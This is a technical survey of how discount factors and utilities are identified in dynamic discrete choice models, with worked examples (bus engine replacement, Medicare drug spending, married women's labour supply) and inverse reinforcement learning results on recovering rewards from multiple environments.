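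But the rank condition fails if entry is also free. The firm can then ignore its past and future and operate whenever this year is profitable, so its choices contain no information about its patience. An agent's choices can be informative about β only if today's choice has some lasting consequence.

The entry cost in this model can be computed from the data. Under the same market conditions, an incumbent and a newcomer face the same future after each choice, so the difference in their log odds of operating equals the entry cost, whatever β is.

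When the problem ends at a known date T, time can be the variable that changes the future but not utility. Yao and colleagues used this idea in a 2012 study of mobile phone plans. In the last period the agent has no future to consider, so its choices reveal its utilities relative to K. If its utilities were the same one period earlier, any difference in its choices must come from looking ahead. Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 3 covers this case. If the restriction compares utilities at two dates, with t' the earlier, at most T − t' discount factors fit, so comparing the last two periods leaves at most one. The final date identifies β only when combined with the assumption that utility stays the same over time.

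### Drug spending and fuel points

Medicare Part D, which covers older Americans' prescription drugs, is one of the more convincing applications. In the plans that Finkelstein and colleagues studied in 2015, patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of additional drugs while their total spending that year was between $275 and $2,510. Between $2,510 and $5,726 they paid all of it. A patient who ignores the future would cut back only after reaching $2,510, but one who looks ahead would start earlier if she was close to that threshold late in the year, because each prescription brings the higher price nearer.

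Abbring and Daljord express this as the restriction that a given prescription has the same utility for the patient at two levels of past spending below $2,510, since she pays a quarter of its price at both. Her prospects differ between the two levels, so Theorem 1 applies.

Rossi's 2018 study of petrol reward schemes uses similar reasoning. Drivers collect points with each purchase and exchange them for rewards once they have enough. Rossi found that drivers bought petrol more often as they accumulated points. If the number of points a driver has doesn't change what a tank of petrol is worth to them now at a given price, the increase must come from the approaching reward. An impatient driver would respond only when the reward was very close.

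In both cases the excluded variable is a record of the agent's own past choices. This is a weakness because people who have already spent a lot on drugs may be sicker and need the next prescription more, and drivers with many points may drive more. The analyst could mistake these differences for differences in patience unless health and driving habits are observed or modeled. Even if the restriction is true, neither study's setting guarantees a unique β.

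### When no discount factor fits

An exclusion restriction makes the model testable, because the equation it implies may have no solution for β between 0 and 1. Abbring and Daljord show this by changing the response in their three-state example from 0.04 to 0.08. The new response exceeds the right-hand side for every β, so the data reject the utility restriction. The current-value restriction still fits, with β = 0.72. In the example where only β = 0.90 satisfies the utility restriction, the data instead reject equal current values, because Dm is zero and L is not.

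With only two states and two actions, equal utility in both states is an extremely strong assumption. Since u_K is zero, the states would not differ in any way the agent cares about, so the model would predict the same choices in both, and any difference in behaviour would refute the assumption.

A formal test checks whether the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. Many estimation programs search only that range, so they report the best value in it even if the test should fail. Abbring and Daljord recommend solving the equation without restricting β to that range.

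A rejection shows that some assumption is false, but not which one. In the earlier two-state example, staying and moving give the same utility in state 1, so equating them is a correct restriction. If the analyst also sets the utility of staying to zero in both states, the equation is

0.5 = −0.5β/(1 − β),

which no β between 0 and 1 can satisfy. With the true utilities of staying, 0 and 1, the right-hand side becomes 0.5β/(1 − β) and the solution is 0.5, the correct value. The exclusion restriction was right and the normalisation was wrong. Abbring and Daljord show that their results carry over when u_K is any constant, or when the analyst knows how it varies between states, but they treat finding u_K as a separate problem.

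A false restriction can also pass the test, if some β happens to solve its equation.

### Several restrictions and noisy data

Excluding a whole variable usually gives more than one equation. If utility depends on y but not on z, the analyst can get an equation for β at each value of y by comparing two values of z. The true β must solve all these equations, but a false solution to one usually will not solve the others.

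Abbring and Daljord give an example in which one equation has the solutions 0.17 and 0.90 and the other has 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 solves both. They conjecture that two equations almost always have just one solution in common, but they don't rely on this because they cannot say which models are the exceptions. Such exceptions have misled economists before. In a well-known model of prices and product characteristics, identification holds in general but fails in the special case that most applied work uses.

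Noise in real data is a more immediate problem. When Abbring and Daljord add noise to the choice probabilities in this example, too little to change their second decimal place, the solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. No value solves both equations, and the closest pair, 0.16 and 0.25, would put β at about 0.2 when it is really 0.90. The example is hard because the original responses are only 0.0068 and 0.0019 in log odds, but a researcher would not know this in advance.

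Their remedy is to report every β that comes close enough to solving the equations, given the sampling error. In the noisy example this gives two separate ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91. A single estimate with a standard error would leave out one of them. The researcher can then compute the utilities and the predictions for each value in both ranges.

### Assumptions about the form of utility

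Many applied studies obtain β by assuming a formula for utility instead of naming an excluded variable. Komarova and colleagues proved in 2018 that β can be point identified in this way. The formula constrains the utilities, as a set of exclusion restrictions would. Hao and colleagues give an example with two actions and 18 states in which the utility of operating a firm depends on four parameters. The 18 utilities must therefore satisfy 14 linear equations, each of which gives a polynomial equation for β.

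However, economists often choose such formulas for convenience. Abbring and Daljord point out that when a study combines a formula with an exclusion restriction, readers cannot tell which one produced the estimate. They suggest estimating β from the exclusion restriction alone and fitting the utilities afterwards, so that a poor choice of formula cannot distort β. The parametric result also requires a known distribution of shocks. Norets and Tang showed that if the distribution may differ from the assumed one, a formula for utility identifies a range of discount factors rather than a single value.

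Hao and colleagues look for assumptions about profit that are weaker than a full formula but stronger than a single equality. For example, if the part of profit that depends on demand is proportional to demand, profits at three levels of demand must lie on a straight line, which gives an equation for β. Weaker assumptions, such as that profit never falls when productivity rises, give inequalities that rule out some values of β. In their simulated model of market entry, the straight-line assumption recovers the true β of 0.95.

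Their other main illustration is less convincing. They assume that the entry cost is the same under all market conditions and report that this assumption alone also gives β = 0.95. In the model as they describe it, however, whether the firm operated last year affects only its entry cost, not what happens next. The difference in log odds between incumbents and newcomers therefore equals the entry cost for every β, as in Abbring and Daljord's entry problem. Requiring that difference to be constant can test the model but doesn't help determine β.

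### Agents who overweight the present

People often prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. No constant discount factor can explain this reversal. Economists commonly model it by multiplying all future payoffs by an extra factor, written λ here, so that a payoff t periods away has weight λβ^t. An agent with λ below 1 is present-biased. (Papers on the subject usually call the extra factor β and the ordinary discount factor δ.)

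Fang and Wang (2015) used exclusion restrictions to estimate a model of this kind for women's decisions about mammograms. The agents in their model may also be partly naive, meaning they underestimate how present-biased they will be later. Fang and Wang treated the model as a general system of nonlinear equations and claimed that its parameters are identified except in rare cases.

Abbring and Daljord dispute this in a separate comment. They argue that Fang and Wang's main theorem has no implications for whether the model is identified, and that its proof is wrong and incomplete. Abbring and colleagues add that Fang and Wang's argument for the existence of an equilibrium cites a result for finitely many states, although the shocks in their model are continuous. Abbring and colleagues nevertheless think the model may still be identified.

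Their own results are for *sophisticated* agents, who correctly predict their future bias. Such an agent disagrees with the choices its later selves will make, so it has to consider where those choices will actually lead. With u_K = 0 and a final date T, the value of the next period to the present self is

V_{t+1} = m_{t+1} + β[λQ_K + (1 − λ)Q̄_{t+1}]V_{t+2},

where Q̄_{t+1} averages the transition matrices using the agent's actual choice probabilities in period t + 1. When λ = 1, this reduces to the ordinary model.

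Choices alone again cannot identify λ or β, because for every pair of values there are utilities that fit the choices. Two exclusion restrictions give two polynomial equations in λ and β. If the restrictions apply to periods t_a and t_b, and the polynomials have no common factor, at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) pairs can solve both equations.

With three periods there is only one pair. In period 2 the agent has one period left ahead of it and weights that period by λβ, so a restriction in period 2 gives L = λβDm₃ and identifies the product λβ. In period 1 the agent also looks two periods ahead. Once λβ is known, the period 1 equation is linear in β, and it has a solution as long as the states in the restriction differ in where the agent's likely choices in period 2 will take it.

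Abbring and colleagues find in simulations of the three-period model that they can estimate the product λβ precisely but not λ or β separately, because the two factors enter the equations in nearly interchangeable ways. They report the same problem in an application to margarine purchases, although the public version of the paper leaves out those estimates because the data have not been cleared for release.

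They attribute the imprecision to the kind of evidence used, since exclusion restrictions measure how strongly the agent responds to its future, whereas present bias appears as preference reversals. They suggest looking instead for people who pay to restrict their own later choices, for example by locking up their savings. A sophisticated present-biased agent has a reason to do this, unlike an agent with λ = 1.

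## Excluded variables that identify the utilities themselves

Abbring and Daljord had to know the utility of the reference action K to find the discount factor from equal utilities. An analyst can instead assume a discount factor and use an excluded variable to recover the utility of every action, including K.

One equality between utilities is not enough for this, because u_K is a separate number in every state. Chou (2016), in *Identification and Linear Estimation of General Dynamic Programming Discrete Choice Models*, therefore excludes a whole variable. He considers two actions, a and K, and splits the state into x, which affects the utility of both, and z, which affects neither but changes what happens next. For the bus fleet, he suggests letting x be an engine's mileage and z a feature of the bus's route. A longer route adds mileage faster, but it may cost no more in maintenance at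 a given mileage. (The restriction would fail if the long routes were also the hilly ones.)

Chou still sets u_K to zero, but only at one value of x in each period. This removes an additive constant that doesn't affect choices and leaves u_K free to vary with x.

### Two mileages and two routes

The simplest case has two values of x, two values of z, and data on the agent's last two periods. In the last period there is no future, so the value of a state is the utility of K plus the excess surplus, V(x) = u_K(x) + m(x). One period earlier, the log odds are

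ln p(a|x,z) − ln p(K|x,z) = u(x,a) − u(x,K) + β Σ q(x'|x,z)[u_K(x') + m(x')],

where q(x'|x,z) is the probability of x' after action a minus its probability after K.

Now compare z₁ with z₂ at the same x. The current utilities don't depend on z, so they cancel. Writing L(x) for the difference in log odds,

L(x)/β = Σ [q(x'|x,z₁) − q(x'|x,z₂)][u_K(x') + m(x')].

Only u_K is unknown. Moving the terms in m to the left gives one linear equation for each x, or Au_K = b in matrix form, with

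A = M(Q_a − Q_K)(I ⊗ 1).

The matrices act from right to left. First, I ⊗ 1 copies each u_K(x) to both values of z. Then Q_a − Q_K gives the change in the expected value of u_K next period from choosing a instead of K. Finally, M subtracts the result at z₂ from the result at z₁.

The rank of A is at most 1 because the two entries in each row sum to zero. Probabilities sum to one, so if the route makes high mileage more likely by some amount, it makes low mileage less likely by the same amount. Adding a constant to u_K therefore doesn't change Au_K. If the rank is 1, only that constant remains unknown, and the normalisation fixes it. The log-odds equation then gives u(x,a) − u(x,K), which doesn't depend on the constant.

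If z has no effect on next period's x, given the current x and the action, every entry of A is zero, so its rank is 0 and the choices contain no information about u_K. The same happens if z affects next period's x equally under both actions, because its effect cancels in Q_a − Q_K.

For example, let K be keeping the engine, a be replacing it, and β = 0.9. A low-mileage engine that the manager keeps has high mileage next month with probability 0.6 on a long route and 0.2 on a short one. A high-mileage engine stays that way until he replaces it, and a new engine has low mileage next month on either route. Subtracting the short route from the long one gives A the row (0.4, −0.4) for low mileage and (0, 0) for high mileage, so its rank is 1.

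Suppose the manager replaces 4.7 per cent of low-mileage engines and 26.9 per cent of high-mileage ones in the last month. In the month before, he replaces 6.4 per cent of low-mileage engines on short routes and 11.3 per cent on long routes. The log odds on the two routes differ by 0.625, and dividing by 0.9 × 0.4 gives V(low) − V(high) = 1.735. The excess surplus is 0.265 higher at high mileage, so keeping a low-mileage engine is worth 1.735 + 0.265 = 2 units more than keeping a high-mileage one.

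An analyst who set the utility of keeping to zero at both mileages would expect the log odds to differ by −0.095, not 0.625. The analyst can therefore also use the excluded variable to test this usual normalisation. If the analyst is confident that the route doesn't affect utility, they can use these data to reject the assumption that worn engines cost no more to run.

### Data that stop before the agent does

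Researchers rarely observe an agent's last period. Chou's next case has the same four states but uses the first two of four periods. The values V₂ and V₃ are now both unknown, and both can depend on z. Write ℓ_t for the column of log odds in period t and m_t for the column of excess surpluses. Subtracting across z gives

M(Q_a − Q_K)V₂ = Mℓ₁/β

M(Q_a − Q_K)βV₃ = Mℓ₂

MV₂ − MQ_KβV₃ = Mm₂.

The top two lines come from the choices in periods 1 and 2. The bottom line comes from the definition of V₂ as the utility of K now, plus the discounted value of the next state, plus the excess surplus.

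Each line contains one equation for each x, so there are six equations in eight unknowns. Adding one constant to every entry of V₂ and another to every entry of V₃ leaves the equations unchanged, so the coefficient matrix has rank at most 6. If its rank is 6, the values are known up to those two constants. The analyst can then compute u_a − u_K in both periods and u_K in period 2. But u_K in period 1 remains unknown, because its level could influence only earlier choices, which the analyst doesn't observe.

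Chou compares the two cases and concludes that observing the final period helps identify only the difference in utilities in that period. This agrees with Magnac and Thesmar's finding that a final date does little to identify utilities.

### The general rank conditions

Chou extends the argument to any finite number of states. There are n states, n_x values of x, and n_z values of z. The matrix A_t contains the same three blocks of equations as the two-period system, with the transition matrices for the dates involved.

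| Setting | Periods observed | Rank condition | What the choices identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities and transitions may change, β known (Proposition 1) | at least 3 | rank of A_t = 2(n − 1) | u_a − u_K at t − 1 and t, u_K at t |
| The same, β unknown and possibly changing (Proposition 2) | at least 4 | as above, and R̃_t has rank 2 | also the discount factors at t − 1 and t |
| Stationary, β known (Proposition 3) | at least 2 | βM(Q_a − Q_K) stacked on M(I − βQ_K) has rank n − 1 | u_a − u_K and u_K |
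| z never changes for a given agent, β known (Proposition S.1) | at least 3 | rank of A_t = 2n − n_z − 1 | as in Proposition 1 |

The general case needs a third period because the transitions may change, so the analyst must see where agents go after the second.

These ranks allow for constants that cannot be determined from choices. In Proposition 1, the values at two dates give 2n unknowns, and an additive constant at each date is undetermined. If z is permanent, like a husband's education, agents with different z never reach the same state, so we cannot tell from their choices whether one group is better off than another. This leaves another n_z − 1 constants undetermined. These constants don't affect the utilities, so the weaker condition is enough.

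The number of equations limits which variables can serve as the excluded variable z. A_t has 3n_x(n_z − 1) rows, so if x takes more than two values, z must take at least three for the condition in Proposition 1 to hold. In the stationary case, two values of z can be enough. Additional actions also help, because with an excluded variable each new action adds an equation for every state but an unknown utility only for every value of x. Without an excluded variable, each new action adds as many unknown utilities as equations.

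All of these matrices except R̃_t depend only on the transitions and β, so an analyst can check their rank without looking at the choices. The check matters because excluding z from utility does not guarantee the required rank.

When the condition holds, the utilities have an explicit formula, so they can be computed without a numerical search. In simulations of a stationary model with 120 states, Chou's estimator took 0.28 seconds, compared with 240 seconds for Rust's standard method, and had smaller mean squared errors. But Chou gave all the estimators the true transitions and discount factor. He also drew the transitions at random, which makes a rank failure less likely than in applications where many variables evolve in similar ways.

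### One more period for the discount factor

The bus example needed an assumed value of β. In the last period, the manager's choices and the excess surplus depend only on mileage. The data therefore reveal the product of β and V(low) − V(high), and for any β, some u_K fits the same choices. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.9, those choices would imply that a low-mileage engine is worth 3.39 units more to keep, instead of 2.

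The two-period system without a final date has the same problem, because its six independent equations have a solution for every β. With a third period, the analyst can calculate u_a − u_K in period 2 in two ways, from periods 1 and 2 or from periods 2 and 3. The two answers must agree, which gives an equation in β and 1/β for each x. Chou treats β and 1/β as two unknowns, which makes the equations linear, and two values of x are enough to solve them. When the transitions can change, the same comparison requires four periods, and R̃_t is the matrix of coefficients on the two unknowns.

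For this to work, the action must affect the transitions, its effect must differ across values of x for a given z, and z must affect the choice probabilities at a given x. Chou shows that these conditions are necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient.

Abbring and Daljord's equation can have several solutions, while Chou's linear equations have only one when the rank condition holds. Chou's result requires the stronger assumption that z does not affect the utility of either action at any x, whereas Abbring and Daljord need only one equality between utilities.

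### Married women's work

Chou applies the method to married women without a college education, using five waves of the British Household Panel Survey taken four years apart between 1991 and 2009. Each woman decides whether to work. Her utility can depend on her own work experience and her husband's income, but not on her husband's work experience, which helps to predict his future income. (Chou also names the husband's education as an excluded variable when he introduces the model, but he doesn't use it in the application.) He sorts each spouse's experience into quartiles and the husband's income into deciles, which gives 160 states, and assumes a discount factor of 0.8 per four-year period, or about 0.95 a year.

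He then asks what would happen if husbands' incomes could no longer move up to a higher decile. When he recovers the utility of not working from the data, he finds that women with below-median experience would work less than they actually did. When he instead normalises that utility to zero in every state, he misses this effect and finds that they would work about as much as before.

This shows that the normalisation matters, but it is weaker evidence for the other prediction. A woman might work more if her husband's prospects worsen. Chou points out that the share of Americans in the labour force fell from 66.2 to 62.7 per cent between 2008 and 2016, while annual growth in real earnings slowed from 3.7 to 1.7 per cent. But those figures include men, come from another country, and cover years when much else changed.

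The exclusion restriction is also open to doubt. Husbands with long careers tend to be older and to have older wives, whose health and retirement plans may affect how much they want to work. The wife's own experience captures only part of this.

The transition probabilities are a further difficulty, because a full table for 160 states would have 160² entries per period. Chou instead builds them from simpler probabilities that depend on one variable at a time. His model lets the husband's income depend on whether his wife works, as the rank condition requires. If her work did not affect her husband's income or experience, any part of the value function that depended only on those two variables would cancel in Q_a − Q_K.

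### Entry costs and rival firms

According to Chou, the closest earlier work is by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, who use exclusion restrictions to recover the costs of a firm that enters and leaves a market. They assume that the researcher observes the firm's revenue and knows its discount factor, and that the firm's problem is stationary.

Some excluded variables cannot separate those costs. In Kalouptsidi and colleagues' example, none of the costs depends on demand, yet very different costs fit the same choices. A firm that operates this year is an incumbent next year whether demand is high or low, so a constant added to the value of being in the market cancels from every comparison between levels of demand.

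To separate the costs, the researcher needs a variable that changes how operating now affects the firm's status next year. The risk of losing a licence might work, if it does not directly affect the costs. A firm with a large scrap value would lose more if its licence lapsed, so its response to the risk would help reveal that value.

When several firms compete, each firm's payoff also depends on what its rivals do. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, explain that if the rivals' strategies are given, each firm faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Single-agent methods then recover u(s,a), but this is only an average of the firm's payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of its rivals' actions. A researcher predicting the effects of a merger needs the separate payoffs from operating alone and from sharing the market, but there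 are more of these payoffs than equations.

A rival's state can supply the missing equations. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2013) describes an entry game in which a firm's profit depends on whether its rival operates this year but not on whether the rival operated last year. The rival's past still affects its choice, because a newcomer must pay to enter. Suppose the rival operates with probability 0.9 if it operated last year and 0.3 if it did not. In the first case, the firm's average payoff is 0.9 times its payoff from sharing the market plus 0.1 times its payoff from having the market alone. In the second, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Because the probabilities differ, these two equations have one solution for the two unknown payoffs.

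Arcidiacono and Miller instead obtain the two equations from different years. If payoffs are constant but market conditions evolve differently over time, the rival's probability of operating can differ between years even when the current state is the same. In their game, leaving the market is final and has a payoff of zero, so the researcher already knows the utility of K.

### What short panels leave unknown

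A survey may follow people for ten years of a forty-year career. Even if the researcher sets u_K to zero in every period, the choices in those ten years depend on the unknown value of each state when the survey ends. Arcidiacono and Miller show that if agents can reach r different states just after the data end, these unknown values leave at most r − 1 numbers undetermined.

The unknown values cancel if there is finite dependence, meaning that two sequences of actions lead to the same distribution of states before the data end. To make the distributions match, Arcidiacono and Miller allow weights on future actions that are negative or greater than one. The weights only serve to cancel terms, so they need not describe anything the agent could do. Arcidiacono and Miller also give an algebraic test for whether suitable weights exist.

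The drawback is that the utilities of the actions in those sequences must also cancel, which can require an odd normalisation. In one example, a worker either stays at home or applies for a temporary job, and each job adds to her experience. The terms cancel only if the gain from applying equals the chance of getting the job times the extra utility that a more experienced worker gets from staying at home, an assumption with no justification beyond making the algebra work.

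An excluded variable avoids that assumption. Arcidiacono and Miller consider three actions and a z that takes two values. Differencing across z gives two equations for each x, or 2n_x in total, and the unknowns are the values of next period's 2n_x states. If the coefficient matrix has rank 2n_x − 1, one period of choices and the transitions that follow are enough. With only two actions there would be half as many equations, and one period would not be enough if x took more than one value. Unlike Chou, they still set u_K to zero, so their restriction recovers the values at the end of the data and the utilities of the other actions relative to u_K = 0.

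The published version of Arcidiacono and Miller's *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels* (2020) shows that short panels identify responses to temporary policies that change payoffs, even when the panels do not identify the utilities. Responses to changes in the transitions are generally not identified without a stricter form of finite dependence.

*Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Chou, Ridder and Shi, 2025) identifies utilities without excluded variables. Its method needs only two periods of data and does not set the utility of any action to zero. Instead, it assumes a linear form for utility and restricts the value function at the end of the data. This reduces the problem to linear equations with a rank condition that the researcher can test, but the resulting utilities depend on both functional-form assumptions.

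### Constant utility and changing transitions

If no state variable can plausibly be excluded, the analyst can use time instead, as Yao and colleagues did to find the discount factor.

If the data include the last two periods and utility is the same in both, subtracting the last period's log odds from the earlier ones leaves

β(Q_a − Q_K)(u_K + m),

where m is the excess surplus in the last period. This determines u_K up to a constant if Q_a − Q_K has rank n − 1. Chou gives a version of this argument with linear utilities.

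Without a final period, the change between periods has to come from the transitions. If the horizon were infinite and neither utility nor transitions changed, the agent would face the same problem every period, and a longer panel would only repeat the same equations. Chou's Proposition S.2 states that if utility is constant and the transition matrices vary over time, four periods of data can identify the utilities of both actions, again without setting u_K to zero in every state.

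Arcidiacono and Miller work out a case that needs only two periods, t and t + 1, because they do set u_K to zero. Let D_t = Q_a − Q_K for the transitions out of period t, and let Q_K,t+1 be the transition matrix under K out of period t + 1. The log odds in the two periods are

ℓ_t = u_a + βD_t V_{t+1}

ℓ_{t+1} = u_a + βD_{t+1}V_{t+2}.

Replacing V_{t+1} with m_{t+1} + βQ_K,t+1 V_{t+2} and subtracting one line from the other removes u_a and leaves

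ℓ_{t+1} − ℓ_t + βD_t m_{t+1} = β(D_{t+1} − βD_t Q_K,t+1)V_{t+2}.

The left side is known. If the matrix in brackets on the right has rank n − 1, the equation determines V_{t+2} up to a constant, and u_a follows.

In their job-search example, such changes come from the chance that an application succeeds, which varies from period to period while the worker's utility at each level of experience stays the same. If staying at home always gives zero utility, each pair of adjacent periods yields its own estimate of the utility of working. These estimates must agree if utility is constant, so a long panel can test that assumption.

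The assumption may well fail. A recession that makes jobs scarce can also make work less pleasant or a second income more urgent, and people's tastes change as they age. But if it holds, the researcher observes choices made with the same utility function under several transition laws, and doesn't have to find a variable that people don't care about.

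## Recovering a reward from several transition kernels or discount factors

Machine-learning researchers first treated the choice of environments as an experimental design problem. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a learner who wants to know what an agent values and can build the environments it acts in. A psychologist does something similar by rearranging a maze to find out what a mouse wants.

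### An experimenter who builds the environments

Their agent has no shocks and no entropy bonus, so it always takes a best action, and its reward depends only on the state. Suppose it heads for square x from every square in a maze. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. A second maze can show that it values y too. In a third, it goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is only 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

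Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, so no experiment can separate them. For this agent, they are rewards that differ only by an added constant or a positive multiple. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A logit agent's behaviour does depend on the multiple, because the shocks fix the unit of utility. Amin and Singh treat this ambiguity as notational and try to remove all other ambiguity. They must also exclude a constant reward, which fits any behaviour.

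If the learner can set the transitions freely, a few experiments are enough. The learner first finds the state with the highest reward by running a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state in the pair. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. Another tournament finds the state with the lowest reward.

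The learner then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, it offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent gambles, staying is worth no more than the gamble. By adjusting α separately for each state, the learner halves the range of possible rewards for every state with each experiment. With 64 states, the learner needs 12 experiments to find the best and worst states, and 7 more to estimate every other reward to within 1 per cent of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. The number of experiments grows with log(n/ε), where n is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

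Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings, so they also consider a learner who must choose from a fixed list of environments. Their algorithm keeps track of all the rewards that fit the observations so far, and picks the environment that will rule out the largest volume of them in the worst case. If the best plan of m experiments rules out a volume V, the algorithm rules out at least V − ε after m ln(W/ε) experiments, where W is the volume at the start. They test the approach on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. The best method that used only one maze was off by more than 5, on average, on the square it misjudged most.

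### Known bonuses

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the learner add a known reward to the agent's private one. Their example is driving, where the private reward covers courtesy to other road users and the known reward is for parking the car. Their proof keeps the transitions fixed. From each state, the agent can stay for good or leave for a fixed reference state. The learner attaches a bonus or penalty to each state, sees whether the agent stays, and adjusts the amount. If every private reward lies between −1 and 1, ten tasks determine all of them to within 0.001, relative to the reference state, however many states there are. Because the bonus is in known units, the scale of the private reward is no longer ambiguous.

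The learner has to search like this because the choices of an agent that always takes the best action show only which option is better. A logit agent's log odds also show how much better it is. The analyst would therefore learn nothing from offering a logit agent a known bonus, because, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed, the agent's choices in one environment already determine how it would respond to the bonus. But its response to new transitions can be informative.

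If the learner cannot choose the tasks, an adversary could set the same one forever, and the learner would never find the reward. Amin and colleagues show that even then, their algorithm makes at most on the order of n² log(n/ε) mistakes, where n is the number of states and a mistake is a task in which the learner's behaviour is worse than the best by more than ε. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of n log(1/ε) mistakes.

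### Errors that fit both environments

Cao and colleagues ask what an analyst can learn about the reward from two environments that nobody designed for that purpose. Their agents follow the logit rule, and the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. Q1_a and Q2_a denote the transition matrices for action a in the two environments, and β1 and β2 denote the discount factors, which the analyst knows.

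Suppose the analyst settles on a wrong reward that fits the choices in environment 1. It must differ from the true reward by (I − β1Q1_a)w1 for each action a, where w1 is the resulting error in the value function. If the same wrong reward also fits environment 2, its error must equal (I − β2Q2_a)w2 for some w2. The analyst will therefore miss the error only if

(I − β1Q1_a)w1 = (I − β2Q2_a)w2 for every action a.

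Adding a constant c to the reward always gives a solution to this equation, with w1 = c/(1 − β1) and w2 = c/(1 − β2) in every state. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if every solution has at least one of w1 and w2 constant across states. Rolland and colleagues point out that the other must then be constant too. If w1 is constant, the left side equals some constant c, and w2 = c/(1 − β2) is the only solution because I − β2Q2_a is invertible.

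Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues follows almost immediately. If the pair is value-distinguishing, at most one reward, up to an added constant, fits the choices in both environments. There may be none, because the choices in the two environments can contradict each other.

The definition is awkward to check directly because it covers every possible w1 and w2. Cao and colleagues say it will hold if the actions have sufficiently varied effects on the transitions, but they don't check it in their numerical example.

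### The rank condition

Rolland and colleagues turn the definition into a calculation. Both agents have the same reward, so the identity that links utilities to choice probabilities gives, for each action,

ln p1_a + (I − β1Q1_a)V1 = ln p2_a + (I − β2Q2_a)V2.

Rearranging puts everything observed on the right:

(I − β1Q1_a)V1 − (I − β2Q2_a)V2 = ln p2_a − ln p1_a.

With n states and k actions, these are kn linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of each state in the two environments. Stack the coefficients for all the actions into one matrix, with a block of n rows

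[I − β1Q1_a, I − β2Q2_a]

for each action a. The minus sign has gone because reversing the sign of a column doesn't change the rank. Theorem 3 states that the choices identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1.

The additive constant keeps the rank below 2n. If the rank is 2n − 1, the equations determine V1 up to a constant, and V1 determines the reward.

If the rank is lower, the equations also allow changes w1 and w2 in the values that are not constant across states. The change w1 adds (I − β1Q1_a)w1 to the reward for each action a. This addition cannot be the same constant c for every state and action, because w1 would then equal c/(1 − β1) in every state. Therefore, two rewards that differ by more than a constant fit all the choices.

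When the rank is 2n − 1, the analyst needs only 2n − 1 of the kn equations to find the values. The remaining kn − 2n + 1 equations impose testable restrictions on the choice probabilities, and if any of these fail, no single reward explains the behaviour in both environments. There is one restriction when there are two actions, whatever the number of states, and there are 55 when there are 18 states and 5 actions.

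Corollary 4 adds a third environment. The matrix now has two blocks of rows for each action,

[I − β1Q1_a, I − β2Q2_a, 0]

[I − β1Q1_a, 0, I − β3Q3_a],

and the rank must be 3n − 1. This leaves 2kn − 3n + 1 testable restrictions. A third environment can help when the first two are not enough, because a wrong reward now has to fit all three.

### How much the environments must differ

Suppose the two environments have the same discount factor. If a state-action pair has the same transitions in both, any error with w1 = w2 satisfies the equation for that pair. For such an error, the equation for each remaining pair requires only that w1 have the same expected value next period in both environments. Ruling out all but the constant errors takes at least n − 1 such equations, so the transitions must differ for at least n − 1 state-action pairs.

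A small local change is therefore not enough. In a maze without random movement, adding a wall between two squares affects one action in each. If the maze has 100 squares, an observer would have to change at least 50 walls to identify a reward that may depend on both the square and the action.

The condition is easier to check if one action has the same transitions in both environments. Then w1 must equal w2, and the condition reduces to the stacked differences Q1_a − Q2_a having rank n − 1.

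For example, suppose the bus company has two depots and groups its engines into 90 mileage bands. An engine that the manager keeps moves up a band each month with probability 0.3 at one depot and 0.6 at the other, where the routes are longer. Replacing an engine has the same effect at both. For keeping an engine, the row of the difference for each band below the top compares that band with the next, and the row for the top band is zero. The 89 nonzero rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 89, as the condition requires.

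The replacement decisions at the two depots therefore identify the utility of running and of replacing an engine at every mileage, up to one constant. The analyst must know the discount factor, but doesn't have to set any action's utility to zero at every mileage. The important assumption is that the cost of running an engine of a given mileage is the same at both depots, and so is the cost of replacing it.

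### Solving the two-state example

In the two-state example, staying has the same effect in environments A and B, and β = 0.5 in both. Moving always succeeds in A, but in B it leaves the agent in either state with probability one half. Subtracting B's transition matrix for moving from A's gives a matrix with rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). This matrix has rank 1, which equals n − 1, so the two environments together identify the utilities.

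| State | Chance of moving in A | In B | Log odds of moving in A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.583 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.417 | −1/2 | −1/3 |

Write d_A and d_B for V(2) − V(1) in the two environments. There is one equation for each state and action. Subtracting the equation for state 1 from the one for state 2 leaves

0.5d_A − 0.5d_B = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 for staying,

1.5d_A − d_B = −1/3 + 1/2 = 1/6 for moving.

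The solution is d_A = 1 and d_B = 4/3. The analyst can now choose any level for V(1) in A. Setting it to 1.948 gives staying in state 1 a utility of 0, and the identity then yields the true utilities, which are 0 for both actions in state 1 and 1 for both actions in state 2. The observed probability of moving from state 1 in B, 0.583, rules out the normalised utilities, which imply 0.661.

The analyst needs only three of the four original equations, so the four together impose a restriction: the log odds of moving, summed over the two states, must be the same in A and B. Here both sums are zero. If the agent enjoyed the act of moving more in B than in A, the sums would differ, and the analyst would know that no single reward fits both environments.

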